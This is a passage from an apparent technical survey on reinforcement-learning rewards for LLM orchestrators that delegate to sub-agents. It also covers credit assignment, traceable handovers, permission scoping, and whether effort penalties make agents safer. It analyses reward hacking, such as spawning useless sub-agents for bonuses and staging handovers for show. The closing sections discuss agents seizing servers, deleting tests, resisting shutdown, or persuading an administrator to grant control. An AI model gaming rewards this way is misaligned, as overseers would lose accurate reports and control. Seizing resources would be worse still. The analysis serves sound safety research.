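The last column shows the ratio of total steps to critical steps. Wu and colleagues call this ratio idealized speedup and warn that redundant sub-agents can inflate it. The third arrangement has the highest ratio in the table, although it takes more total steps and more critical steps than the second. A designer who rewarded the ratio would therefore encourage wasted work. Critical steps also only approximate time, since one tool call may take a second and another a minute.

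### What the swarm achieved

Moonshot calls the trained system Agent Swarm and compared it with the same model working as a single agent:

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

WideSearch tests how well agents collect large numbers of facts, and its score reflects both how many facts an agent finds and how many of its entries are correct. The swarm needed between a third and a little over a fifth of the single agent's time to reach the same score, with the greatest saving at the highest target, 70%. Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, *Kimi K2.5*, also reports an 80% reduction in running time in internal evaluations.

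Parallel work explains less of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp than the table suggests. A single agent that discards old material when its memory fills up scored 74.9%, which is 14.3 points above the baseline, compared with 17.8 for the swarm. Each sub-agent starts with an empty memory and returns only its conclusions, so part of the swarm's advantage is that the orchestrator has less to read.

The swarm could also do far more work. In the BrowseComp test, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps and each sub-agent had up to 100, so ten sub-agents could take 1,000 steps between them. Moonshot's results compare accuracy and time, but not total steps or tokens. According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm*, swarm tasks use significantly more of a user's credits than ordinary ones.

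Moonshot doesn't give enough detail for another team to reproduce the reward. It gives no values for λ₁ and λ₂, no schedule for lowering them and no formula for r_parallel. It also doesn't explain how the system decides that a sub-agent has finished its task. Most importantly, Moonshot shows no training run without the bonuses, so the rise in accuracy during training could have come from the bonuses, the limit on critical steps or the choice of tasks. Parallelism rose too, but it probably would have risen simply because it was rewarded.

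Its successor, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. Moonshot AI says that Agent Swarm now runs on K3 with up to 300 sub-agents and that the training method is still PARL, with frozen sub-agents and a three-part reward. But the company's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), does not mention how Moonshot trained the model to delegate. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the longer technical document, describes nine specialized teacher models whose skills Moonshot combined into one model, and does not mention a reward for delegation either. The public descriptions show no change to the reward, but they give too little detail to establish that Moonshot used the same one again.

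K3 also makes the K2.5 swarm's older BrowseComp result less impressive. K3 scored 90.4%, 12 points higher, with a memory of a million tokens and no technique for discarding old material. K3 is a much larger model, so its longer memory may not be the reason. But the swarm's advantage comes partly from saving memory, so it may shrink as models' memories grow.

### Rates, thresholds and penalties

In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), any agent can start copies of itself, which can start further copies. One model plays all the roles, and training updates it on the work of every agent in the tree. An agent's reward is

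own success + λ × average success of the sub-agents it started

With λ = 0.4, an agent receives a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 1.27 if it succeeds and two-thirds of its sub-agents succeed. An agent that starts no sub-agents gets no bonus.

Averaging stops the bonus from growing with the number of sub-agents. If an agent succeeds and so do ten sub-agents it started on trivial tasks, a bonus of 0.4 for each sub-agent's success would give it a total reward of 1 + 4 = 5. With the average, it gets 1.4. Gandhi and colleagues tested both versions in TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game in which the agent makes items from other items. With a bonus per success, the model started more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate collapsed after step 40 of a 50-step run. With the average, training stayed stable.

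This is the clearest experiment on how agents exploit a delegation bonus. The average removes the incentive to start ten useless sub-agents, but an agent that starts just one on a trivial task still earns 1.4, compared with 1 for doing all the work itself.

Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero on two of their three benchmarks, because the untrained model already delegated often enough to learn from the results. They used the bonus only on Oolong-Real, where agents answer questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The table compares their recursive agents with the single agents they trained. Steps and times come only from tasks on which both kinds of agent scored.

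| Test | Score | Steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 20% → 88% | 252 → 694 | 180 → 73 |
| DeepDive, web research | 24% → 40% | 5 → 121 | 13 → 233 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.20 → 0.32 | 7 → 62 | 13 → 175 |

Delegation improved all three scores but saved time only in the crafting game, where 84% of the calls that started sub-agents ran at the same time as others. In DeepDive, under 2% did, and most questions form a chain in which each search depends on the last. A bonus for parallel work would be pointless on such questions, although delegation still helps.

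ParaManager, which Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, uses thresholds instead of an average. It is a model with 4 billion parameters that directs larger ones, and its reward is the sum of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

correctness + format + diversity + efficiency

Half of the diversity reward depends on whether the average number of calls per round reaches a threshold, and half on whether the number of different tools does. Calls beyond the threshold earn nothing more, so the orchestrator has no incentive to add them. The efficiency reward averages a length score and a tool-cost score. Each score is 1 up to a target, then falls linearly to 0 at twice the target.

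The weakness is that the four parts count equally and three of them don't depend on a correct answer:

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Diversity | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one tool, one call at a time, twice the target cost and length | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, one tool, one call at a time, within the targets | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong, several tools in parallel, within the targets | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
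| Right, several tools in parallel, within the targets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A low-resource wrong answer with parallel calls earns the same reward as a low-resource right answer without them, and more than a high-resource right answer. Yuan and colleagues found that ParaManager beat other orchestration methods. But they first trained it to imitate successful rollouts and then used only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which may have left it little time to exploit the reward. In a longer run, a correctness gate like those used for tool-use penalties would be safer.

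Penalties can also lead an agent to delegate without any bonus. In SELFCEST, the subject of *General learned delegation by clones* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a main agent starts helpers that run on the same model weights. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for the main agent's text and another for the text of the longest-running helper. If x is the number of tokens beyond the first 512, the penalties are

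main agent: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−x/256))
longest helper: 0.2 × (1 − e^(−x/512))

If the main agent solves a problem alone in 1,000 tokens, it earns 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. If it writes 400 tokens and three helpers write 400 each, the total rises to 1,600 tokens, but no agent exceeds the free allowance, so the reward is 1. The penalties favour dividing the work much as a limit on critical steps does, and they are also unaffected by any helper that writes less than the longest one.

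On difficult arithmetic problems, SELFCEST generated an average of 930 tokens, against 1,924 for the original model. Li and colleagues also trained a model with the same reward but no ability to start sub-agents, and it averaged 1,455, so the savings probably did not come from the penalties alone. But arithmetic is a favourable case, because a multiplication such as 247,723 × 763,182 is easy to delegate in one short message.

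### Rewarding only the answer

Wu and colleagues' method, LEAD-RL, instead rewards only a correct final answer, with no bonus for delegation, short rollouts or speed. The orchestrator and its sub-agents share one model, and both learn.

It is hard to decide what each sub-agent should learn from the team's result, because a team can succeed despite a misleading report or fail despite a good one. During training, another language model therefore reads each sub-agent's report and the evidence behind it, and labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. Ruling out a plausible wrong answer counts as helpful, while a correct guess without evidence is neutral. If the labeling model is less than 80% confident, the label becomes neutral.

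The label does not add reward. It only decides whether the sub-agent shares in the team's advantage. Wu and colleagues use groups of four rollouts. If one of the four succeeds, the sub-agents receive the following advantages, and those for neutral reports equal the team's:

| Report | In the successful rollout | In a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1.73 | −0.58 |
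| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

The method then divides these figures by the number of sub-agents that have a non-zero advantage, so a large team does not affect training more than a small one. The orchestrator always receives the team's advantage, and no label can raise its reward, so it gains nothing by starting a useless sub-agent.

Wu and colleagues first trained Ling-3-Flash to imitate examples of delegation and then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning on BrowseComp:

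| Training | Correct answers | Critical steps per question | Ratio of all steps to critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Then training the orchestrator only | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
| Then training everyone on the team's result | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| Then LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

LEAD-RL had the best accuracy and the fewest critical steps, although its reward did not include any incentive for speed. Accuracy was only one percentage point higher than with imitation alone, which could be chance. Critical steps fell much more, but only back to about the 251 that Ling-3-Flash took before any of this training, because imitation had made its rollouts much longer. Accuracy was far higher than before training. On a separate set of validation questions, critical steps stayed roughly constant during LEAD-RL while accuracy rose by 6.8 points.

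Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports save the orchestrator from repeating searches, but they did not measure this directly. The share of reports judged helpful rose from 27% to 32%. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because the same kind of judgment guided the training.

### When a bonus is worth adding

The two approaches start from different models. Moonshot's parallel term is meant for an orchestrator that rarely delegates. Wu and colleagues' model had already learned to delegate by imitation, which accounts for most of its improvement with sub-agents, from 58.0% to 72.5%. When they trained only the orchestrator, without a bonus, accuracy fell but the model did not go back to working alone. Evidently, a model that has learned to delegate can keep doing so when it is rewarded for correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues' crafting and web-research experiments support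 this, since the model learned to delegate well with λ at zero.

The bonus may still help the models it was designed for. The missing experiment would train a model that rarely delegates, both with and without a temporary bonus, on the same tasks and with the same step limits. Another option is to train such a model to imitate examples of delegation, which it can't exploit by starting useless sub-agents. But the examples must be good, and the model may copy their faults, including their length.

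The designs also differ in what they assume about speed. If users are waiting for the result, a designer has a reason to limit critical steps, because a reward for correct answers doesn't itself encourage speed. If cost matters more, the limit has to cover total work instead. A drawback of LEAD-RL is that it needs a reference answer for every training question and a strong model to judge every report.

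| Design | Reward for delegating | Pressure to save time or work | Do the sub-agents learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Temporary bonuses for starting and finishing | Limit on critical steps | No |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | Average success of sub-agents, often with weight zero | Step limit for each agent | Yes |
| ParaManager | Bonus above a threshold | Targets for length and tool cost | No |
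| SELFCEST | None | Penalties for the main agent and the longest helper | Yes |
| LEAD-RL | None | None in the reward | Yes |

A designer who adds a bonus can combine the safer parts of these schemes by rewarding the sub-agents' success rate instead of their number, giving the bonus only when the final answer is right, and eventually reducing it to exactly zero. Requiring a right answer makes trivial tasks less rewarding but doesn't remove the incentive to create them. In the Kimi example, they would still earn a bonus on the 40% of questions that the orchestrator gets right alone.

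### Finding out what delegation was worth

The value of delegating is the expected reward after delegating minus the expected reward had the orchestrator worked alone from the same point. Each rollout gives evidence about only one of these. Suppose the orchestrator delegates in all eight rollouts of a group and six succeed. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, which sum to zero across the group. Training may teach the orchestrator which instructions work better, but not whether to delegate, because the rollouts would look the same even if working alone would have succeeded nine times out of ten.

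A mix of rollouts with and without delegation helps only if the orchestrator made both choices under similar conditions. It may delegate mainly when it is already stuck, in which case its delegated rollouts fail more often than the others, even if delegation improved every one of them.

The direct way to measure a helper's contribution is to rerun the task without it. Li and colleagues define a helper's *difference reward* as the team's reward minus the reward it would have earned without that helper's work. Calculating this exactly would mean repeating everything the main agent did afterwards, including starting any later helpers, so they used a substitute that needs less computation. A helper that returns no readable answer gets no training signal from the rollout, and every other helper receives the team's advantage. This kept training stable but misassigns some credit. In one of their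 examples, a helper that multiplied two numbers correctly still received a negative advantage because another helper had made a mistake.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates the difference each role makes in a small team by removing that role and checking whether the result changes. In one team, a Thinker sends a message to a Solver, and the Thinker gets credit mainly when the Solver would have failed without the message. The method requires extra checks during training.

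*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes smaller changes. Its orchestrator writes a complete plan before any work begins. The plan sets each agent's role, model size and which other agents' results it will receive. The method then changes one entry and runs both versions. It can replace a specific role with a generic one, choose the next smaller model, or remove one link between agents.

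Suppose the original plan assigns a large model to check a calculation and earns a reward of 1.30, while the same plan with a smaller model earns 1.38 because the answer is still right and the smaller model costs less to run. The difference is −0.08, so training makes the smaller model more likely in that entry. The comparison affects no other part of the plan. Differences below a minimum size have no effect, and a cap limits the effect of large ones. GRPO still trains the whole plan, with a reward that subtracts a penalty for each agent and each link.

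Chen, Liu and colleagues compared training with and without these changes:

| Test | Correct answers | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 83.1% → 84.3% | −15.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 93.4% → 94.3% | −10.2% |
| AQuA, algebra | 85.4% → 86.2% | −31.7% |

The accuracy gains are small, and on AQuA the gain is two questions out of 254. The token savings are more convincing for the changes together than for each change alone. On AQuA, training without the model-size change used 3,590 tokens per question, more than the 3,013 used without any of the changes.

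Comparing two versions of a plan by running each once is unreliable when the agents' answers vary. If both versions succeed 70% of the time, one will succeed and the other fail in 42% of pairs by chance. Such errors cancel out over many comparisons, but a designer with a small budget should run each version several times.

The changes in COLLATOR can show whether an agent needs a specific role, a large model or another agent's result. None of them removes an agent, so they don't test whether to delegate at all. Each change also makes the plan simpler or cheaper, so none tests whether a larger model or another link between agents would have helped. Adding a version in which the orchestrator works alone would test whether to delegate, and would take one more run.

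A designer can run a similar test without editing plans by forbidding sub-agents in four of every 16 rollouts for each question, much as *Learning When Not to Act* forbids tools in some rollouts, and requiring them in another four. Over 200 questions, this gives 800 rollouts of each kind, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points. The designer should choose these rollouts at random before they start, so that the orchestrator's difficulties cannot influence the choice, and exclude any delegation bonus from the comparison. Sorting the results by type of question shows where sub-agents improve the answers and where the orchestrator does just as well alone.

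## Making each handover visible and checkable

### Agents that leave the work to others

Work can pass from one agent to another without any agent assigning it. If a team shares one reward, an agent that does nothing earns as much as the agents that do its work. Researchers call this the *lazy agent* problem.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) explain how one agent in a team can become inactive, using the example of a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player has become the better scorer, the team scores less on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice. In a simple experiment where one learning program controlled two agents, only one of them became active.

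The usual remedy is to give each agent its own share of the credit. Sunehag and colleagues split the team's estimated value into a sum, with one part for each agent:

team value ≈ value from agent 1's observations and action + value from agent 2's

Training adjusts both parts to fit the team reward, so the designer doesn't have to write separate rewards. In two-player mazes, agents trained this way did better than agents that each learned directly from the team reward, and than a single program controlling both players.

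Another method compares what an agent did with what it might have done. The difference reward does this by replacing the agent's action with a default, which takes an extra simulation for each agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which avoids these simulations by training a critic to estimate the team's value for any combination of actions. COMA then subtracts the average estimate over the agent's possible actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting this average does not bias the learning, because the average does not depend on the action the agent chose.

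Suppose the weaker player stands still 80% of the time, passes 10% of the time and shoots 10% of the time. The second column shows the critic's estimates of the team's chance of scoring.

| Action | Chance of scoring | Credit to the player |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.30 | +0.014 |
| Passes | 0.36 | +0.074 |
| Shoots | 0.10 | −0.186 |

The average is 0.286, so passing now earns clearly more credit than standing still. But shooting still loses credit, and a player who might become a good scorer gets no more practice than before. The estimates also need data that an idle agent lacks. According to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), the average measures an agent's contribution accurately if the agent has tried each action often enough in that state.

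### Lazy language models

A language model can write too many different messages for a critic to average over them all. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines laziness in such models using ReMA, an existing method in which a planner and a solver, both the same model with different instructions, take turns on a mathematics problem. During training, the solver began to return blank replies or repeat the planner's text, and the planner ended up doing the solving. This delegation is invisible because the transcript contains a turn from each agent but no entry showing that the solver handed the work back.

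They traced part of the problem to a detail of the training formula, which divides each rollout's effect by its number of turns. If two rollouts succeed with the same advantage, each turn in a two-turn rollout gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn in a four-turn rollout gets 1/4. Early in training, rollouts with a lazy solver had fewer turns, so training reinforced them more strongly. (The researchers add that short failures are penalized less than long ones, but the same division makes the penalty per turn larger.)

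Their corrected method drops the division and rewards each turn for its influence on the next one. To estimate this influence, they hide a turn from the model and measure how much the probability of the following turn changes. They also let the solver discard its earlier work and start again. These are the average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
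| One agent, GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Planner and solver, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Planner and solver, corrected method | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With a lazy solver, the pair did worse than one agent alone. The corrected 7B pair scored 52.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Its score fell to 47.9% when the researchers restored the division and to 45.3% when they removed the reward for influence.

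Influence is not the same as usefulness, though. A confident mistake can change the next turn as much as a correct step does, so the reward for influence has to stay small beside the reward for a right answer. (As printed, the formula also gives a negative score to a turn that makes the next one more likely, so anyone reusing it should check the sign.)

### The parts of a visible handover

Suppose a user asks whether a ferry ran late more often in 2025 than in 2024. The orchestrator has a folder containing the departure logs, staff files and contracts. It gives the counting to a sub-agent, and the trace records five things:

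| Part | Entry in the trace | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit action | 10:02, the orchestrator issues the command that starts a sub-agent | When the work changed hands, and who decided it |
| Named recipient | `logs-1` | Which of several identical copies did the work |
| Written brief | "Count departures over five minutes late in each year. We need this to compare punctuality. Some rows for 2024 appear twice." | Whether the instruction was sound |
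| Scope of permission | May read the two departure logs and run code | What the sub-agent could have seen or changed |
| Returned report | 10:09, "2024: 212 of 4,100. 2025: 305 of 4,080. Duplicates removed, cancelled sailings left out. Source: both logs, departure column." | What came back, and how to check it |

Suppose the user later objects that a cancelled sailing should count as late. According to the report, the sub-agent left cancellations out, and the brief didn't mention them, so the orchestrator's instruction was incomplete and the count itself may be fine. Without the brief to check, the mistake would look like careless counting by the sub-agent.

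### The event graph

With several sub-agents, a list of entries in order of time no longer shows which result came from which instruction. Zhang's survey of orchestration traces therefore treats a trace as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is one event, with a label that gives the agent, the agent's role and the content. Each arrow links an event to a later one that depended on it. If a second sub-agent looks up whether the ferry's timetable changed, the graph looks like this, reading from left to right:

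```
split the question
 ├─ start logs-1 ── brief ── run code ── report ─┐
 └─ start web-1 ─── brief ── search ──── report ─┴─ combine ── answer
```

A reader who doubts the answer can follow the graph's lines back to the report, the tool call and the brief that led to it. If no agent starts another and the team stays the same, the graph reduces to the ordinary sequence of states and actions in reinforcement learning. Zhang offers the graph as a way to keep records and compare methods, not as a new theory of learning.

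The survey comes with a file format for such graphs. Each file must contain the events, arrows, rewards and costs, and the format includes event types for human interventions and safety incidents. It can store a reference to a message instead of its text, so a company can publish the structure of a trace without revealing private prompts. Readers of that version can see that a handover took place but can't judge the brief.

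The graph also shows only the handovers that the software records. When work passes through a shared file, as in the example of the three suppliers, the arrow is missing and someone has to infer it.

### Cited reports in SearchSwarm

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a research system, *SearchSwarm*, in which briefs and reports are the only link between agents. The main agent starts a sub-agent with a written brief. The sub-agent searches the web without seeing any of the main agent's earlier work, and cannot start sub-agents of its own. The main agent receives only the final report, so it can't watch how the sub-agent reached its conclusions. (The restriction applies to the main agent, and a log can still keep every step for human readers.)

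To compensate for this, the instructions require the brief to explain why the task matters, what the main agent already knows, what is uncertain and which leads have failed. The report must cite a source for every important conclusion, and the source must state the claim or directly imply it. If the sub-agent saw only a search engine's summary of a page, it must say so in the citation.

In one example, the question contained seven clues to an Australian motorway. The main agent sent out three sub-agents, which all named the same road. The main agent then found that the clue about the builders didn't quite fit, and sent two more sub-agents to check the contractor and the funding before it answered. The extra check was worthwhile because the sub-agents were copies of one model and could all make the same mistake.

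Lan and colleagues first tested the instructions on DeepSeek V3.2, an existing model, using 200 questions from BrowseComp:

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No sub-agents | 47.7% |
| Command for starting sub-agents, with a bare description | 50.0% |
| Full instructions on delegating, briefing and citing | 57.7% |

The full instructions helped much more than the command alone. But they changed several things at once, so the test can't show how much the citations contributed.

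The same instructions had no effect on a smaller model, Tongyi DeepResearch, which never started a sub-agent. Lan and colleagues therefore trained it to imitate successful rollouts, excluding any that cited nonexistent sources. Its score on the full BrowseComp set rose from 43.4% to 68.1%. Part of the improvement came from better research in general, since the trained model scored 52.0% on the 200 questions with sub-agents switched off, compared with 43.5% for the original.

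The trained main agent also seems to use the citations. On GAIA, 26.4% of its tool calls opened web pages and only 11.1% were searches. Lan and colleagues say this is mainly because the agent followed links in the reports to verify them. The experiments measured whether answers were correct, not how often a cited page supports the claim, so a designer who needs reliable reports should check a sample by hand.

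Each handover carries a short label for the main agent's own use, which the sub-agent never sees. A log that keeps the label but omits the brief could mislead readers about what the main agent asked for.

### Only the permissions a task needs

A brief sets out a sub-agent's task but doesn't restrict what it can do. In the ferry example, the orchestrator could have given `logs-1` the whole folder, including staff files, and the count would have been the same. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't train an orchestrator to keep permissions narrow. Training on past rollouts doesn't either, because they record which files a sub-agent opened rather than which ones it needed.

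*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes the missing information from Agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions for doing a kind of job, including the tools and files for each step. A teacher model received a task and a step-by-step procedure based on a skill, and gave each sub-agent a scope, meaning a list of files and tools. Some files were behind access controls, so a badly chosen scope could make the step fail. The same model separately judged the results without seeing the procedures, and kept 2,871 of 4,413 rollouts. The researchers removed the procedures from the kept rollouts and trained other models to imitate those rollouts.

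They tested the models on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing sub-agents. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the task called for.

| Model | Tasks completed | Precision for tools | Precision for files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, before training | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| 35B, after training | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| 4B, before training | 38.8% | 48.1% | 21.7% |
| 4B, after training | 45.0% | 57.3% | 43.9% |

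Narrower permissions coincided with more completed tasks. In one test with satellite images, the untrained 35B model gave an image analyst a whole directory and three tools, while the trained model gave the analyst the two images, one metadata file and permission to read. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, and the untrained model completed four. Even after training, about two fifths of the file access the larger model granted was unnecessary.

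Precision has to be paired with a second measure. If the orchestrator gives `logs-1` eight files and the task needs two, precision is 25%. If it gives only the 2024 log, precision is 100%, but the comparison is impossible without the other file. The benchmark's overall score accounts for this by multiplying the permission scores by the share of tasks completed.

Penalizing the orchestrator for every file it grants would discourage it from delegating, because it could avoid the penalty by doing the work itself with its own full access. Scoring the average precision of the scopes, and only when the answer is right, would remove this incentive to avoid delegating.

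### Deferring to a trusted adviser

The other agent may also be a human or a trusted program that knows more than the learner. A lazy-MDP makes an agent hand over control by penalizing it for acting. Kosoy (2017) gets the same behaviour from uncertainty alone in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an essay that is mostly a mathematical proof. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an adviser. When it delegates, it sees what the adviser did, so each handover is an explicit entry in the agent's history. The agent gets no bonus for delegating and no penalty for using the adviser's time.

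Suppose a control room has a red lever and a blue lever. One runs the plant and the other destroys it, and the agent doesn't know which is which, so it delegates to an adviser that it knows never causes a catastrophe. The adviser pulls the blue lever. The agent concludes that blue isn't the lever that destroys the plant, and from then on it pulls the blue lever itself.

The general method works the same way. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and how the adviser would behave in it. From time to time it picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones, and plans as if it were true. Before each step, it looks for an action that the adviser might take under every hypothesis still on the list. If it finds none, it delegates, and the adviser's choice helps it narrow the list.

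Kosoy calls an adviser *sane* if it never takes an action that causes a large and permanent loss and always has at least some minimum probability of choosing a nearly optimal action. A sane adviser can otherwise perform quite poorly, and the agent can learn to outperform it.

The result limits the agent's *regret*, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Regret over n steps grows no faster than n^(3/4), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the limit on the average loss halves. The formulas in the proof imply that the limit on the expected number of delegations only doubles, apart from some unlikely cases. The agent asks for help less often over time because it has less left to learn.

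Michael Cohen objected in a comment that the result seems to cover only environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. The objection is based on a line in the proof that discards states the agent can never reach. A trap the agent could fall into is reachable, so the proof doesn't discard it, and the objection seems to fail.

Kosoy has a more serious reservation, which is that the adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe. This is unrealistic for humans and rules out the case that most interests Kosoy, an AI that helps prevent catastrophes people can't prevent themselves. One extension allows for *corrupt* states, in which neither the adviser nor the reward is reliable any longer, but it also requires that the adviser never lead the agent into one. The agent also stops deferring once it is no longer uncertain, so a designer who wants a person to approve certain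 actions permanently has to require that separately.

### Rewarding visibility itself

A designer could also reward the orchestrator directly for every handover with a complete record. Suppose the orchestrator answers 70% of questions correctly alone and 75% with a sub-agent's help, and receives a bonus of 0.05 for each such handover.

| Behaviour | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
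| Works alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Delegates through a shared file, with no record | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Delegates once, with a record | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Works alone, then records three handovers for show | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The bonus makes recorded delegation earn more than hidden delegation. But the orchestrator earns the most by solving the problem itself and then asking three sub-agents to confirm the answer. This is still spurious parallelism, even if every brief, scope and report is properly documented.

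No experiment found so far rewards an agent for disclosing its delegation. Zhang sorts the rewards in a selected pool of 84 works, up to May 2026, into eight families, none of which is for disclosure. No work in the pool trains agents to stay easy for a person to redirect mid-task. *SearchSwarm* and *From Procedures to Permissions* come closest, but both teach by example and have no bonus that an agent could exploit. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because Zhang reports that when a judge scores the messages between agents, the agents learn to write longer ones.

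Making a complete record a condition for the task reward would be safer. A rollout with a faulty record would earn nothing, and extra handovers would earn no extra reward. But the condition can still discourage delegation. If the orchestrator leaves something out in 10% of the rollouts in which it delegates, delegating earns 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, which again makes working alone the better option. The designer should therefore let the software fill in as much of the record as possible. For example, the command that starts a sub-agent can log the time, the recipient, the scope and the exact text of the brief.

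Permissions can also block hidden handovers. If a sub-agent can't read a shared file, the orchestrator can't use that file to pass it work, so the reward doesn't need to discourage this.

None of this distinguishes a real handover from one made for show, since both leave the same entries. To tell them apart, the designer needs to rerun tasks without the helper's report, which is the same test that measures a helper's contribution. One unchanged answer is weak evidence that a handover was for show, because a real check often confirms what the orchestrator already had. If the reports make no difference over hundreds of tasks, the handovers are probably for show.

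## Whether economical agents are safer

### The case for laziness

Designers usually penalize steps and tool calls to save time and money. Some people hope that an agent which avoids effort will also leave the rest of the world alone. *Laziness in AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from a common worry in AI safety, that a capable agent has a reason to gather money, computing power and protection against shutdown because they make almost any goal easier to reach. Most people don't behave like this, and the author thinks this is because they like comfort and fear hard work, not because they lack intelligence.

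One proposal is to make half of an agent's remaining utility, the quantity it maximizes, depend each hour on keeping its work below a set limit. An agent that stays below the limit secures 50% of its utility in the first hour, 75% by the end of the second and 87.5% by the end of the third. If the user judges the task after ten hours, only 1/1024 of the utility depends on that judgment. Exceeding the limit in the tenth hour would lose just as much, and exceeding it earlier would lose more. The agent therefore never gains by exceeding the limit, even if doing so would guarantee success, provided that the designer can measure all of its work.

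Commenters also suggested limiting an agent's energy use, planning computation or patience. An energy limit might lead an AI that values human smiles to speak kindly to people rather than wire their facial muscles into permanent smiles, which would take far more energy. Limiting the computation spent on planning would favour simple plans that people can understand and react to. An agent with little patience would strongly prefer early rewards, so it would have little use for a long plot, and a hostile one would probably act too soon to succeed.

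A penalty for effort can discourage an agent from gathering resources. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, and taking over extra servers raises the agent's chance of success from 90% to 95% but requires 20 extra steps, each with a penalty of 0.01. The agent would gain 0.05 in expected reward and lose 0.20, so it would leave the servers alone. The argument that simple plans are safer is weaker. An agent told to make a program pass its tests could delete the tests, and the simplicity of that plan helps only if someone reads it in time to stop the agent.

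### Why laziness may not last

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against the idea that economical agents are safer. It begins by distinguishing being lazy from being easily satisfied. People who claim to have no great ambitions may still agree that they would wipe out malaria if a friendly genie made it easy. Similarly, a step penalty does little to stop an agent from making a large change to the world if the change takes three steps and improves the result. This shows that laziness does not remove ambitions, but not that an agent trained on a narrow task has any.

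A more capable agent achieves more with the same effort. If a better agent can take over the servers in 3 steps instead of 20, it loses only 0.03 to the penalty and gains 0.05, so the same penalty no longer stops it. The designer would have to raise the penalty each time the agent improved, but a higher penalty also makes the agent give up on hard tasks.

A lazy agent might also build a harder-working one to do its work. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, building a helper takes 60, and handing over a task takes 1. Building the helper reduces the agent's total steps if it has four or more tasks to do. An agent whose episode ends after one task has no reason to build it, and neither does an agent that is penalized for the helper's steps as well as its own.

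Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that training would change a model only superficially. They argue that it might talk and act lazily, but that the habit would not survive in an AI that developers had pushed until it could cure cancer, or in one that modified itself. In experiments, models trained with penalties for tool use made fewer calls, even on new questions, so the training changed more than how they talked. But the researchers did not make those models much more capable and check whether the habit lasted.

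This prediction rests on the claim that plans to push the world in one direction are simpler and more stable than plans to push a little, not too much, and never build anything that pushes harder. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a recurring lesson of past research but cite no particular results. Even if they are right, the claim counts against agents meant to push only a little, and a step penalty doesn't produce that kind of agent. An agent with a step penalty maximizes the task reward minus the penalties, so it already pushes as hard as it can in one direction, towards a quick success.

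Their last point, that companies would not train lazy agents because persistent ones earn more, is only partly convincing. Developers have good reason to penalize wasted tool calls, which cost money. But the safety proposal also requires agents that give up on hard problems, and developers have much less reason to train those.

### Few actions, little effect, little optimization

The word "lazy" covers three different properties. An agent may take few actions, have little effect on the world, or do little *optimization*, meaning that it doesn't search hard for the plan with the highest score. Suppose an agent has to free some space on a company's server:

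| What the agent does | Actions | Effect | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the first large file it finds, which is the customer database | 1 | Large | Little |
| Reads 200 old log files and deletes one that nobody needs | 201 | Small | Moderate |
| Compares a million plans, then sends one message that persuades an administrator to give it control of every server | 1 | Large | A lot |

With a penalty per action, the total penalty is 201 times as high for the harmless behaviour as for either of the other two. Limiting optimization would rule out the third behaviour but not the first.

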